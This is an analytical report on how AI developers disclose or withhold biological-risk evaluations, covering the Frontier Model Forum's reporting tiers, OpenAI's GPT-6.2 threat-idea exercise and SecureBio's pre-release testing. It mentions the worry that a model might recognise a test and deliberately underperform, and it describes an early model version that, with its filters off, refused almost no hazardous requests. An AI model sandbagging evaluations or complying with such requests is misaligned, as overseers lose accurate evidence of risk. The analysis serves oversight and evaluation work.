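The July entry for xAI was already out of date when the index appeared, because xAI had published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April, with a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) listed seven biological and chemical tests, including the virology test and open-ended questions on laboratory protocols. The results are for the final released version unless otherwise stated, so refusals may have lowered some biology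 scores. The company, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.7 on September 21, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026).

The entries for Mistral and the Chinese companies need the same caution, because they cover particular models as of June 3, 2026, and not later releases. The index also omits some important developers, including Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3. In a software-engineering comparison that xAI published in its Grok 4.6 card, Kimi K3 scored 69% and Grok 4.6 scored 67%. The comparison doesn't show what Kimi K3 knows about biology, but the model is capable enough that its omission matters.

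A blank entry means the Future of Life Institute found no published account of tests, though the company may still have run some. Z.ai said it had tested the same version of GLM-5 that it released, but gave no details of chemical or biological tests. It also told the institute it had not commissioned any outside testing before release.

A lack of national rules may partly explain the silence in China. The institute found no binding national rule there that explicitly addressed risks from the most advanced models. A draft Shanghai standard lists help with biological and chemical weapons as a high-risk capability, but its specific testing requirement covers only hacking. Chinese companies may also be less used to making voluntary promises, because they look to regulators for guidance. Mistral, a French company, has been silent too.

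The institute also grades companies. For risk assessment, a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D− and the remaining four an F. These grades also cover hacking and other risks, outside testing, and rewards for people who find flaws. An F means that a company has given outsiders little reason for confidence, but it does not measure how dangerous the company's model is. The overall grades are even less useful for judging that danger, since one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

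### What outsiders can find out for themselves

If a company releases a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without the company's help. They can run any benchmark whose questions they have, try different prompts and tools, and remove trained refusals to see what the model knows. They can also compare several companies' models on the same test under the same conditions, which is rarely possible from company reports.

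Ho and Berg cite outside tests of five models by the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2024, and analyses by the research organisation RAND that together covered more than 30 models. But in two cases the testers didn't name the models. Results for unnamed models can help a government track the technology's progress, but readers can't use them to check a particular company's claims. Ho and Berg also found that outside tests took place less often than companies' own, so a new model could be in use for months before anyone outside the company published biological results for it.

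If a company does not release a model's weights, outsiders can test only what the company lets them use, but they can still publish results quickly. On September 1, 2026, less than three weeks after the date on the Grok 4.6 card, the biology software company LatchBio published an analysis of the model. Part of the analysis tested whether the model could recognise and refuse 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard, while still completing routine work.

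Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, according to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026). LatchBio combines the two rates in a harmonic mean, a type of average that is low if either number is low. The simple version of the calculation is:

2 × 59.2 × 64.8 ÷ (59.2 + 64.8) ≈ 61.9

LatchBio also weights the figures by the number of trials, and xAI reports an average of 62.1%. A model that refused everything would score zero because it would complete no routine work.

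xAI presented the result as a success, and compared with its competitors it was. No other model in the test scored above 50% on both measures. But Grok 4.6 still failed to refuse about four in ten of the hazardous tasks. The test also measures how well the safeguards work, so it can't show how much help the model could give someone who got past them.

Outside tests are generally better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Expert answers show that the model has the ability, unless it has memorised the test. Poor answers are harder to interpret, especially from a closed model, because safeguards may have blocked better ones and only the company can test the model without them.

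Outsiders also can't test a version that the company never released, or find out what the company knew on launch day. What the company knew matters most in disputes like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing the preview in May could not have shown whether Google had finished its own tests in March.

Some companies give selected outside testers access to models before release, but the results may not be published. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators may publish freely about a released model, but need OpenAI's approval to publish the results of tests done before release. It also said that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private.

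### Reasons for not publishing

Information hazards can justify withholding sensitive details, but they are a much weaker reason to withhold every result. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all published scores on SecureBio's virology test without revealing its questions. If a model's weights are public, anyone with a suitable benchmark can measure the score anyway. A company might still fear that publishing a high score would attract malicious users to an open model with weak safeguards. That concern is serious, but it is also a reason to reconsider releasing the weights and to tell a government about the result. It doesn't justify refusing to say whether the company ran any tests.

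Companies may also withhold results to protect commercial secrets, but they often publish scores that help them sell a model. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI compares the model with its rivals on tests including coding, legal work and mechanical design. Any company that publishes such comparisons would struggle to argue that a biology score reveals too much.

A small developer could reasonably skip a laboratory trial because of its cost, since a trial takes months and many participants. It could still publish scores from a multiple-choice benchmark, which is marked automatically and costs much less. The institute found that none of the nine companies had reported a laboratory trial for the models in its July index.

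A company may also believe that the risk is small. The institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of the most advanced models. They could be right about their own models, and publishing low benchmark scores would be a simple way to support that view.

None of these reasons fully explains why some companies publish nothing. Ho and Berg suggest that companies also have an incentive to test too little or to report less than they find, because worrying results can lead to extra safety work. Competition adds to this pressure. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the drive to be first had grown stronger and that safety standards were slipping across the industry. Nobody outside a company can prove that these pressures are why it kept quiet. But publishing does expose a company to closer criticism, as critics could question OpenAI's and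 Anthropic's verdicts in detail only after the companies had published the evidence.

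## The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for publishing and withholding

Danger is the most serious reason for withholding a result and the hardest for outsiders to check, because the evidence of danger is in the withheld material. In March 2025, six of the largest US developers proposed general rules for what to publish. Their scheme, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), has three tiers: one for the public, one for trusted networks, and one for the few people who have to act on the information.

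The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies fund and run. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board of six, one executive from each company, and revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, to join, a company must publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing risk, show that its safety reviews can delay a release, and fund the Forum for at least three years, but it doesn't have to publish test results.

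The Forum calls the tiers general recommendations that reflect its members' preliminary thinking. It set no deadline for publishing anything, so Google did not go against the recommendations when, a week after they appeared, it gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing any dangerous-capability results. The Forum also called for regular updates, but its *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, includes no newer version.

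Forum members publish more than other developers. All four members among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index had published both test results and a verdict, while none of the other five had published both. Membership may not be the cause, since the Forum admits only companies that can already show a record of safety work.

### What goes in each tier

Under this precautionary scheme, companies should share information more widely only if they are highly confident that it will neither help anyone do harm nor draw attention to a dangerous idea.

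| Tier | Item | Why the Forum puts it there | Can the result move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: public | Research question | Shows what the test was for | No |
| | Scientific field | Gives context | The sub-field only |
| | Outline of the method | Lets experts assess the result | No |
| | Methods and results for public benchmarks | Public discussion improves these tests | No |
| | Participants' expertise and AI experience | Shows possible biases | The details only |
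| | Models tested | Lets others repeat the test | Yes |
| | Sample tasks | Makes the result concrete and helps other testers | Yes |
| | How the company calculated the scores | Lets others check them | Yes |
| | Main findings, including the risk level | Supports trust in safety claims | Yes |
| | Limitations | Prevents misreading | No |
| 2: trusted networks | Full threat models | Experts need the detail, but others could misuse it | Yes |
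| | Detailed methods | May include hazardous or proprietary material | No |
| | Detailed analysis and interpretation | Experts can give feedback, but some results are hazardous | Yes |
| | Elicitation details | Could help people misuse a model | Yes |
| 3: private | Specific weaknesses in a model | People could exploit them | Yes |
| | Training data that raises biology scores | Misuse, commercial interests and unwanted attention | No |
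| | Private test sets | Only people making decisions about the model need them | No |

The name of a tested model can move between tiers. A company should normally say which model it tested, but if the model is unusually good at producing harmful information and has poor safeguards, naming it could attract people who would misuse it. Even then, the Forum recommends naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help reduce the danger. A specific weakness stays private until the developer fixes it or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

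Some of the experts the Forum consulted wanted companies to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders need the evidence to check the claim, and if it is true, the results contain less information that could help someone cause harm. But when a model crosses a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that a company may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level.

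A single model can fall under both rules. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology but not Critical. The High rating is a reason to publish less, while the finding that it isn't Critical is a reason to publish more. The Forum doesn't address this case. One sensible answer would be for OpenAI to give the most detail about the tests it used to assess the Critical threshold.

The scheme is less open than STREAM about elicitation. STREAM requires a full description of it, unless a third party attests to the sensitive parts. Many of the Forum's experts also wanted this information to be public, but they didn't reach a consensus, so the Forum put it in Tier 2. The Forum suggests companies could still publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation, or general information such as whether the model had tools.

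The other, more serious difference is that the Forum puts detailed interpretation of results in Tier 2, although critics of the 2025 reports mainly complained that companies didn't explain how they got from scores to verdicts. Parts of that explanation may be hazardous, but a sentence such as "we would have changed our verdict if the model had beaten the experts on both tests" would not help anyone make a weapon.

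The Forum also recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or entirely private. This looks too strict. Hong and colleagues published such details of their laboratory trial, which the Forum helped pay for. Without those details, readers could not have seen how little the trial showed about smaller effects.

### Who is in the trusted networks

The Forum's examples of trusted parties are government agencies, vetted researchers, other AI developers, important suppliers and outside organisations that help with sharing. Sharing began among developers, with an agreement that the Forum's six members signed in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of techniques for getting around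 safeguards, and improved safety protocols. The Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies next, and to set up more channels with governments "as needed".

Companies can use such an exchange to fix their models, but it does little for outside scrutiny. A rival may well spot a flaw in another company's test, but it can't tell the public because it has agreed to keep the exchange confidential.

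### Four grounds for withholding

The information hazard argument applies to facts that would give someone an ability they don't already have. It is a good reason to withhold full threat models, hazardous answers, unfixed weaknesses and the most effective elicitation methods, but not anything a student could find in a textbook.

Drawing attention to a dangerous idea can do harm even when every fact is public. Suppose experts read a thousand published papers and list the five that worry them most. The list would contain no new science, but it would save a malicious reader a long search. The Forum calls this an attention hazard. This hazard can justify withholding the specific threat ideas a model produced, or the sub-field in which the model did unusually well. But a company can easily apply this argument too broadly, since almost any alarming result might attract attention.

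The Forum doesn't mention the separate problem of contamination, in which test questions leak into later models' training data. Contamination is the best reason for keeping a set of harmless questions private. It applies equally whether the model did well or badly, so it never justifies withholding a score. It is also a reason for caution about Tier 2, because other developers are the most likely to train a model on the questions by accident. Contamination no longer matters once the testers retire a test.

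Commercial secrecy can justify withholding training data, a test that a company paid to develop, or an elicitation technique that rivals would copy. Because it protects the company rather than the public, it should carry less weight when the withheld detail bears on safety. The Forum accepts commercial secrecy, concerns about misuse, and unwanted attention as reasons to withhold training data, so readers can't tell which of them led to the decision.

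Companies could solve that by giving the reason for each omission. Readers would then know what would have to happen before the company could publish the information, such as a weakness being fixed or a test being retired.

Two tests show how to make such decisions without knowing how any model scored. Both received money from the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages. SecureBio offers the 322 questions of its Virology Capabilities Test to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, but not to the general public. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and in December 2025 the Forum reported that their release was awaiting an information hazard review. Because reviewers assess the test's content rather than a particular company's results, nobody can use such a review to hide a bad score.

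### The threat-idea exercise for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's exercise with two pandemic scientists is a good case for the scheme, because almost everyone would agree that some of the results should stay secret. The system card passage that Turner quotes gives the exercise's purpose, the experts' field, the model variant and the prompting style, all of which belong in Tier 1. OpenAI also published the overall verdict. The specific findings would fall into Tier 2 or Tier 3, and OpenAI withheld them as an attention hazard.

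OpenAI was, if anything, stricter than the Forum recommends. The experts worked in a secure environment and nobody shared details beyond the testing group, but even Tier 3 lets a company show information to government agencies that need it.

Readers can conclude that two specialists tried a version of the model without guardrails and were unimpressed. They said it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or new threats. Refusals are unlikely to explain the weak result. The model could still have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, as Mowshowitz worries, and only someone with the transcripts could look for signs of that.

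Readers can't conclude that the model produced nothing dangerous, because a model can be weak overall and still have one good idea. OpenAI's explanation also leaves unclear what it needed to withhold if the model had no new ideas. The model may have repeated known ideas that are still better not publicized, or the experts may have written down their own concerns while assessing it. But the published verdict is equally consistent with a generally poor performance with one alarming exception.

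OpenAI asked the experts to try to obtain sensitive, non-public information about both existing and new threats. The quoted verdict covers only new ideas, and the passage gives no result for existing threats.

The exercise also does not fit either of OpenAI's thresholds. It simulated a non-specialist looking for new threats. The High threshold concerns novices and known threats, while the Critical threshold concerns, among other things, experts and new threats. OpenAI seems to have treated the exercise as background, since it described it as a pilot and put it at the end of the biological and chemical section, after the tests it used to assess the thresholds.

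OpenAI could have published more without revealing any of the ideas, including how many hours the experts spent, how they judged whether an idea was new, whether they agreed, and how many ideas they rated as both new and plausible. "None out of 40" would have been much more informative than "weakness". If the number had been alarming, OpenAI might have had a reason to give only a range. SecureBio published scores for a railfree variant of the same model, but its benchmarks measured knowledge, research workflows and refusals, so they can't confirm what the two experts found about new ideas.

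### Can a company hide bad news this way?

The main objection to the Forum's scheme is that the company decides what is too dangerous to publish. The company knows the result when it decides, it has a product to sell, and its critics can't see what it left out. The scheme makes this worse by letting a company publish less as the result becomes more alarming. Under the scheme, even some main findings may be too sensitive to publish, such as one that confirms a specific new threat.

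McCaslin and colleagues give reasons to take the incentive seriously. In ordinary capability tests, companies have sometimes tried several versions of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. They couldn't cite danger as a reason for withholding details, so they risked outsiders noticing. With a biological result, a company could leave out the unflattering part and present the omission as responsible.

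The evidence for the accusation is limited so far. When Google, OpenAI and xAI released models in 2025 without results, none claimed that the results were too dangerous to publish. Companies also publish some bad news. In the same system card as the threat-idea exercise, OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 models had reached its Critical threshold for hacking and had become less resistant to attempts to get around their safeguards.

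The scheme also limits what a company can hide. Even when a model crosses a threshold, the Forum expects the company to publish the overall risk level, which is the most important piece of bad news. The greater danger is in borderline cases, where a company has to decide whether mixed evidence means that a model has crossed a threshold. It can publish a reassuring verdict and keep the awkward evidence in Tier 2 without lying or even thinking of itself as hiding anything.

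So the objection is strong even though nobody has shown that a company abused the scheme in this way. Readers can't tell an honest omission from a convenient one, which also hurts honest companies because they can't prove their honesty.

### How outsiders could check

Third-party attestation deals with this most directly because someone outside the company sees the withheld material. McCaslin and colleagues recommend it even for hazards that STREAM doesn't list. Its value depends on who chooses the third party and whether that party is free to give an unfavourable answer. The tobacco industry selectively funded sympathetic scientists, and an AI company could similarly keep inviting the least worried reviewers.

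OpenAI could have come close to an attestation with very little extra work. The two experts had already seen everything, so they could have published a signed statement, in their own words, that the quoted verdict fairly represented their report and that nothing in the withheld findings contradicted it. OpenAI would still have chosen the testers, but readers would no longer have had to trust its choice of quotation.

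Redacted sample questions show what a test measures. The Forum puts them in Tier 1 and recommends that companies publish one question from each benchmark, with details such as the name of a virus removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all members, but none of them did this in the reports that Reed and colleagues graded, all of which came out after the scheme. A sample question can't reveal a result that a company withholds, though, and the company might pick a flattering question unless it draws one at random. For an open-ended exercise like OpenAI's, removing the dangerous parts of a transcript might leave almost nothing.

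A company could also state whether the omissions change the conclusion. For example, it might write that it had withheld three findings because they could draw attention to dangerous ideas, and that readers who saw them would reach the same conclusion. This short statement would reveal nothing hazardous. Readers couldn't verify it, but a whistleblower, a court or a later investigation could show it to be false, a risk the company doesn't take if it says nothing.

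If companies gave full copies to government institutes, the institutes could compare evidence from several companies and, in some countries, act on what they found. This fits the Forum's scheme, which includes governments in both restricted tiers. But each extra copy can leak, an institute needs staff with the right expertise, and a government may want its own country's companies to succeed. The public may also learn nothing, since some government testers prefer to keep their findings private. Sharing a copy therefore helps readers most if the institute publishes at least one sentence on whether it agrees with the company's verdict.

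For the GPT-6.2 exercise, it would have been best for OpenAI to state the effect of the omissions and for an institute that had read the experts' full report to confirm that statement. That would have required OpenAI to relax its rule against sharing details beyond the testing group.

### When silence gives the result away

If a rule lets companies withhold more after a bad result, readers who know the rule can infer a bad result from what is missing. The Forum doesn't discuss this additional weakness.

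Suppose that one test in ten produces an alarming result, and that a company publishes the details after 90% of its reassuring results but only 20% of its alarming ones. In 100 tests, it would withhold the details of nine reassuring results and eight alarming ones. The probability that a withheld result is alarming is then:

8 ÷ (8 + 9) ≈ 47%

Noticing that the details are missing raises a reader's estimate of the probability from 10% to almost 50%. A malicious reader can do the same calculation, so withholding the details may draw attention to the model that the company wanted people to overlook.

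The company can avoid this by deciding before a test which details to withhold, and withholding them whatever the result. A missing detail would then leave the probability at 10%. But readers would also lose the details of the 90 reassuring results, even though most of those details could have been public. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a list of threat ideas, which is almost always risky to publish, but not for benchmark scores, which reveal far less.

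OpenAI withheld the specific findings of its exercise even though the verdict was reassuring, so the missing findings are not much of a warning sign. But if OpenAI repeats the exercise with its next model and publishes no verdict, many readers will suspect that the model did well. OpenAI could prevent this by promising now to publish the experts' rating each time, on a fixed scale from weak to strong.

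## SecureBio's independent report on GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio published its own account of testing GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas OpenAI chose which sentences to publish from the two pandemic experts' report on the same model. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on October 26, 2026, and SecureBio sent its first findings, including a gap in the model's safeguards, on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on November 6. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio published a summary and a full technical report on December 2.

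### The versions and the tests

SecureBio tested six configurations of the model. Three had the full safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public product. Two, an early version and its November replacement, had the biological filters around the model switched off but kept the refusals trained into it. The sixth was the railfree variant, which OpenAI has not released.

The tests included five knowledge benchmarks, two agentic tests and a refusal benchmark called BioTIER. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand to test its knowledge and see whether it would answer high-risk questions. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose the methods.

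On the Virology Capabilities Test, the early version with its filters off scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It also scored about 61% on an updated edition that is harder to answer using shortcuts. This is some evidence that the first score reflects knowledge of virology rather than test-taking skill.

Both scores were about three points higher than those of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, a difference of about ten questions on the original 322-question test. The difference is small, but SecureBio ran the test at least ten times per model, so luck in a single run is unlikely to explain it. GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly better than its predecessor on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge.

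In one agentic test, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. The railfree variant scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the tool. Scores above 100% apparently mean that its version worked better than the published one. In the other agentic test, a hazardous task related to DNA order screening, the railfree variant scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% scored by GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant.

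SecureBio concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was highly capable but not a distinct step up in biology. An earlier OpenAI model had made a clearer advance. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that it beat every previously tested model on three of four knowledge benchmarks.

### Scores that leave out refusals

SecureBio's knowledge scores are refusal-corrected, which means that they count only the questions the model answered. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 40 and gets 36 of the other 60 right. Its two possible scores are:

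Raw: 36 ÷ 100 = 36%

Refusal-corrected: 36 ÷ 60 = 60%

The raw score counts each refusal as a wrong answer, so it better reflects how much help a user would get from that version of the model. The corrected score better measures the model's knowledge only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. It might have got all 40 right, for a true score of 76%, or none, for 36%. Models are most likely to refuse the most hazardous questions, and if those are also the hardest, the corrected score of 60% is too high.

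The uncertainty shrinks as the model refuses fewer questions. If it had refused only five and got 57 of the other 95 right, its corrected score would still be 60%, but its true score would be between 57% and 62%. Readers therefore need the number of refusals as well as the corrected score. A railfree variant largely avoids the problem because it refuses few or no questions. SecureBio's chart for the virology test shows four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with corrected scores of about 59% to 62%, so the correction probably didn't distort the result much.

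### The version that rarely refused

SecureBio's most important finding came from the hazardous agentic test, which a safe model should refuse to do. The table shows how often each version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused.

| Version | Trained refusals | Filters around the model | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree variant | No | Off | 0% |
| Early version | Yes | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version | Yes | Off | 100% |
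| Three versions with production safeguards | Yes | On | 100% |

Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused every request on this task when tested with their filters off. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none. It sometimes made a request safer before helping, but SecureBio warned that such help could still be useful for harmful purposes.

Users of the public product would not have encountered this gap while its filters were on, because the versions with production safeguards refused every request from the start. But if someone got past the filters, or OpenAI switched them off for customers with trusted access, the model's own refusals would be the main safeguard left.

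If the filters miss 1% of hazardous requests, 100 out of every 10,000 would reach the model. The early version would respond to about 98 of them. If the updated version refused 99% of hazardous requests in real use, it would respond to one. This assumes that a request that gets past the filters is no more likely than any other to get past the model's training. A well-disguised request might get past both, so the training probably adds less protection than this calculation suggests.

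OpenAI finished its repair within a week of the first findings, possibly using a method it had already built. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had trained that model so that its refusals could be made stricter for users OpenAI flagged as high risk.

A refusal rate of 100% is reassuring, but the true rate could be lower. If a model fails none of *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. With 100 requests, up to about 3% could get through, and with 1,000 requests, up to about 0.3%. When OpenAI made the update, it also knew which behaviour SecureBio had criticised, so the model could have improved on this task without improving on similar ones. BioTIER helps to check that a model doesn't also refuse harmless questions. Its 542 prompts range from catastrophic topics to ordinary biology that a model should discuss, according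 to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

### Results before and after safeguards

The case is a good test of an argument made by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025). *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* calls for companies to report how a model performs both before and after they add safeguards. Results without safeguards estimate the harm someone could do if every protection failed, while results with safeguards give a minimum estimate for the product as sold, since people keep finding new ways around the protections.

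Bowen and colleagues consider the four combinations of whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether it reliably refuses harmful requests. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and reliably refuses is probably safe to release, even with open weights. If it lacks dangerous abilities but complies with harmful requests, it may still be safe, but the company needs better safeguards before it builds a stronger model. A dangerous model that reliably refuses may be safe to offer from the company's own servers, but not as open weights. If a dangerous model complies, the company should fix it before releasing it in any form.

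Readers need both sets of results to judge GPT-6.2 Astra. The railfree scores show how capable the underlying model was, and the tests under production safeguards show that the public product refused the task. Together, the results suggest a dangerous model that reliably refuses, which fits OpenAI's decision to run it on its own servers with strong safeguards.

But even together, the two sets of results would not have revealed the fault, because the railfree variant refused nothing and the versions with production safeguards refused everything, both before and after OpenAI's repair. The problem appeared only when SecureBio removed the filters and left the trained refusals in place. Companies with several layers of protection should therefore report results for each layer separately. This would add little work, because they could use the same questions to test one more version of the model.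 It would also help vetted customers, who may use a version without the filters.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports and found that few covered both stages. Google had reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards on. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" model without saying how often it refused, and models that Meta described as "without guardrails" still refused some requests. OpenAI's report on o1 was the best, comparing the two stages in detail. SecureBio avoids this vagueness by publishing a refusal rate for its railfree variant, which was 0% on this task.

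In early 2025, outside evaluators mostly saw only finished products, but their access has since improved. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI kept the biological filters off throughout, so the results could not show what the filters would have blocked. By October, SecureBio had access to models with and without the filters. Not every recent test covers both versions. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AISI switched off the hacking safeguards, and it warns that the results don't describe the public product.

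### The rules SecureBio works under

SecureBio follows AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent assessments. SecureBio belongs to the forum and helped write the standard, so it is partly judging its own work when it says it complies. The full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review against AEF-1, so readers can check the claim point by point. AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness about methods, and sensitive information. SecureBio has published its own rules under each of these headings and added some more.

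SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the company will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It publishes which versions it had access to and for how long. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge an important ability or safeguard, it says so in the public report.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and does other assessments without accepting any money. It states in every public report whether the company covered the costs. No payment may depend on the results, and no developer may have financial or organisational control over the work.

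SecureBio controls the analysis and the text of its public reports. The developer sees a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but it has no right to remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also withholds dangerous information. To decide what is dangerous, it uses the list of topics that BioTIER expects models to refuse, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments. Because the list is drawn up in advance, it is harder to change to suit a particular result.

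When SecureBio removes something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Readers of OpenAI's threat-idea exercise needed such a statement. If SecureBio later finds an error or changes its mind, it publishes a correction.

Other rules protect the tests. SecureBio keeps some questions private and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on the others, which would suggest that the others had leaked. It gives developers overall scores instead of results for each question, and bars them from training on any part of its tests. These rules make it harder, but not impossible, for a company to fix its model only on the questions it failed.

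### OpenAI's account of the model

OpenAI published its system card four days after it received SecureBio's final report. In the card's overview, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, or attempts to trick them into complying, so it had adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. These adjustments may include the repair that followed SecureBio's findings, but they must go beyond it, because SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI also adjusted GPT-6.2 Sol. SecureBio also describes a simpler failure, in which the model rarely refused when its filters were switched off, even without a jailbreak.

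OpenAI deserves credit for admitting that something had got worse, but its sentence doesn't show whether refusals had fallen from 100% to 95% or almost to zero. SecureBio gives the rates before and after the repair, and the rate for earlier models. The card's change log would be a natural place for OpenAI to record those figures.

SecureBio and OpenAI largely agree about the model's ability. Both found small gains on some tests and small losses on others, which supports OpenAI's view that the model is not much stronger in biology than the last one. But this support is weaker than it looks, because the worry that the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly applies to both sets of results.

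### How independent the assessment was

SecureBio had 18 days in all to test the model, including four before it reported its first findings and a week with the updated versions. It had tested GPT-5.5 for only about a week. The short period does little to weaken the finding about refusals, because SecureBio found that fault within the first four days. It matters more for the reassuring results, because with more time SecureBio might have gotten better work out of the model or found a request that the updated version would not refuse.

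OpenAI also decided whether there would be an assessment at all. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims and add independent methods and expertise the company lacks. It recommends them "where appropriate", which lets the company decide when that is. OpenAI cited "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as part of its evidence on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. It therefore uses outside testers to find faults it can repair, and SecureBio did this well in October. That role differs from an inspector's, because an inspector can come without an invitation and their findings can stop a release.

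A company that decides who can test its models may also have some control over what gets published. Under SecureBio's rules, a developer can't delete bad results, but OpenAI requires its approval for publishing pre-release tests, so it could keep a whole report private by refusing. An evaluator might also soften its wording to be invited back. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is friendly in places. In it, SecureBio hoped that its analysis would help OpenAI "continue to deploy AI models that lessen the risk of biological misuse".

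SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra included a result that was unfavorable to OpenAI. Publishing it is good evidence of SecureBio's independence in this case, although OpenAI had already fixed the fault. A report on a fault that was still present at launch would be stronger evidence.

Payment raises a similar worry. Thorough tests are expensive, so it is reasonable for a company to cover an evaluator's costs, but an evaluator that hopes to test the company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Disclosing the payment lets readers take this incentive into account but doesn't remove it.

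SecureBio's public report appeared 15 days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's rule is to publish "alongside the company's report", so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Until then, people deciding whether to use or restrict the model had only OpenAI's account of how the model's refusals had changed. SecureBio's rules allow a brief assessment statement in place of a report, and one paragraph on launch day would have given those people most of the information they lacked.

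SecureBio's access led to the repair, which OpenAI completed before anyone published anything, so the delay did not affect it. Publication then let everyone else learn that the repair had been necessary. Nobody could have discovered this by testing the public product, because it refused every request. This is the best argument for letting outsiders test unreleased versions of a model.

### What an audit would add

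In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a much broader outside check, in which auditors would use non-public information to verify a company's safety claims and would examine the whole company as well as its models. The proposal's four assurance levels differ in how much the auditors can see and how far they have to trust the company. The authors stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

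| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Also samples of training and testing logs, decision records, and staff across the company | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any model, system or decision | Several million dollars a year |
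| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also the computing hardware, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

SecureBio's assessment resembles the technical part of an AAL-1 audit. It lasted a few weeks, and SecureBio could compare versions of the model with different safeguards. But a full AAL-1 audit also includes interviews with key staff and a review of how the company makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They consider the two highest levels unachievable with current methods.

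An AAL-2 audit of GPT-6.2 Astra could have answered several questions that SecureBio's tests leave open. With access to training and testing logs, auditors could have investigated why the early version stopped refusing and checked whether OpenAI's own tests had caught the problem before SecureBio did. They could have read the decision records to find out who approved the release and what those people knew. They could also have confirmed that the version OpenAI released on November 17 was the one that had passed the tests.

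There are reasons to be cautious about the proposal. Deeper access increases the number of people who could leak a company's secrets, and audits can become a formality. If only the more careful companies take part, they take on a burden that the others avoid. Several of its authors also work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, though that doesn't make them wrong.

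Brundage and colleagues draw lessons about independence from failures in financial auditing, such as the missed fraud at Enron, the American energy company. They trace such failures to auditing firms that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators are in a similar position because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between an auditing job and a company they had audited. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

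Under the proposal, auditors would also list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse if the company changed any of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that would mean testing the refusals again whenever OpenAI changed the model or its filters.

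## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its biological filters had not run on part of its operations for eleven months. Outside testers can check a company's filters only on the versions of a model they can reach, and they would not normally see this part of Anthropic's operations. The report is the second in a series that the company began in February.

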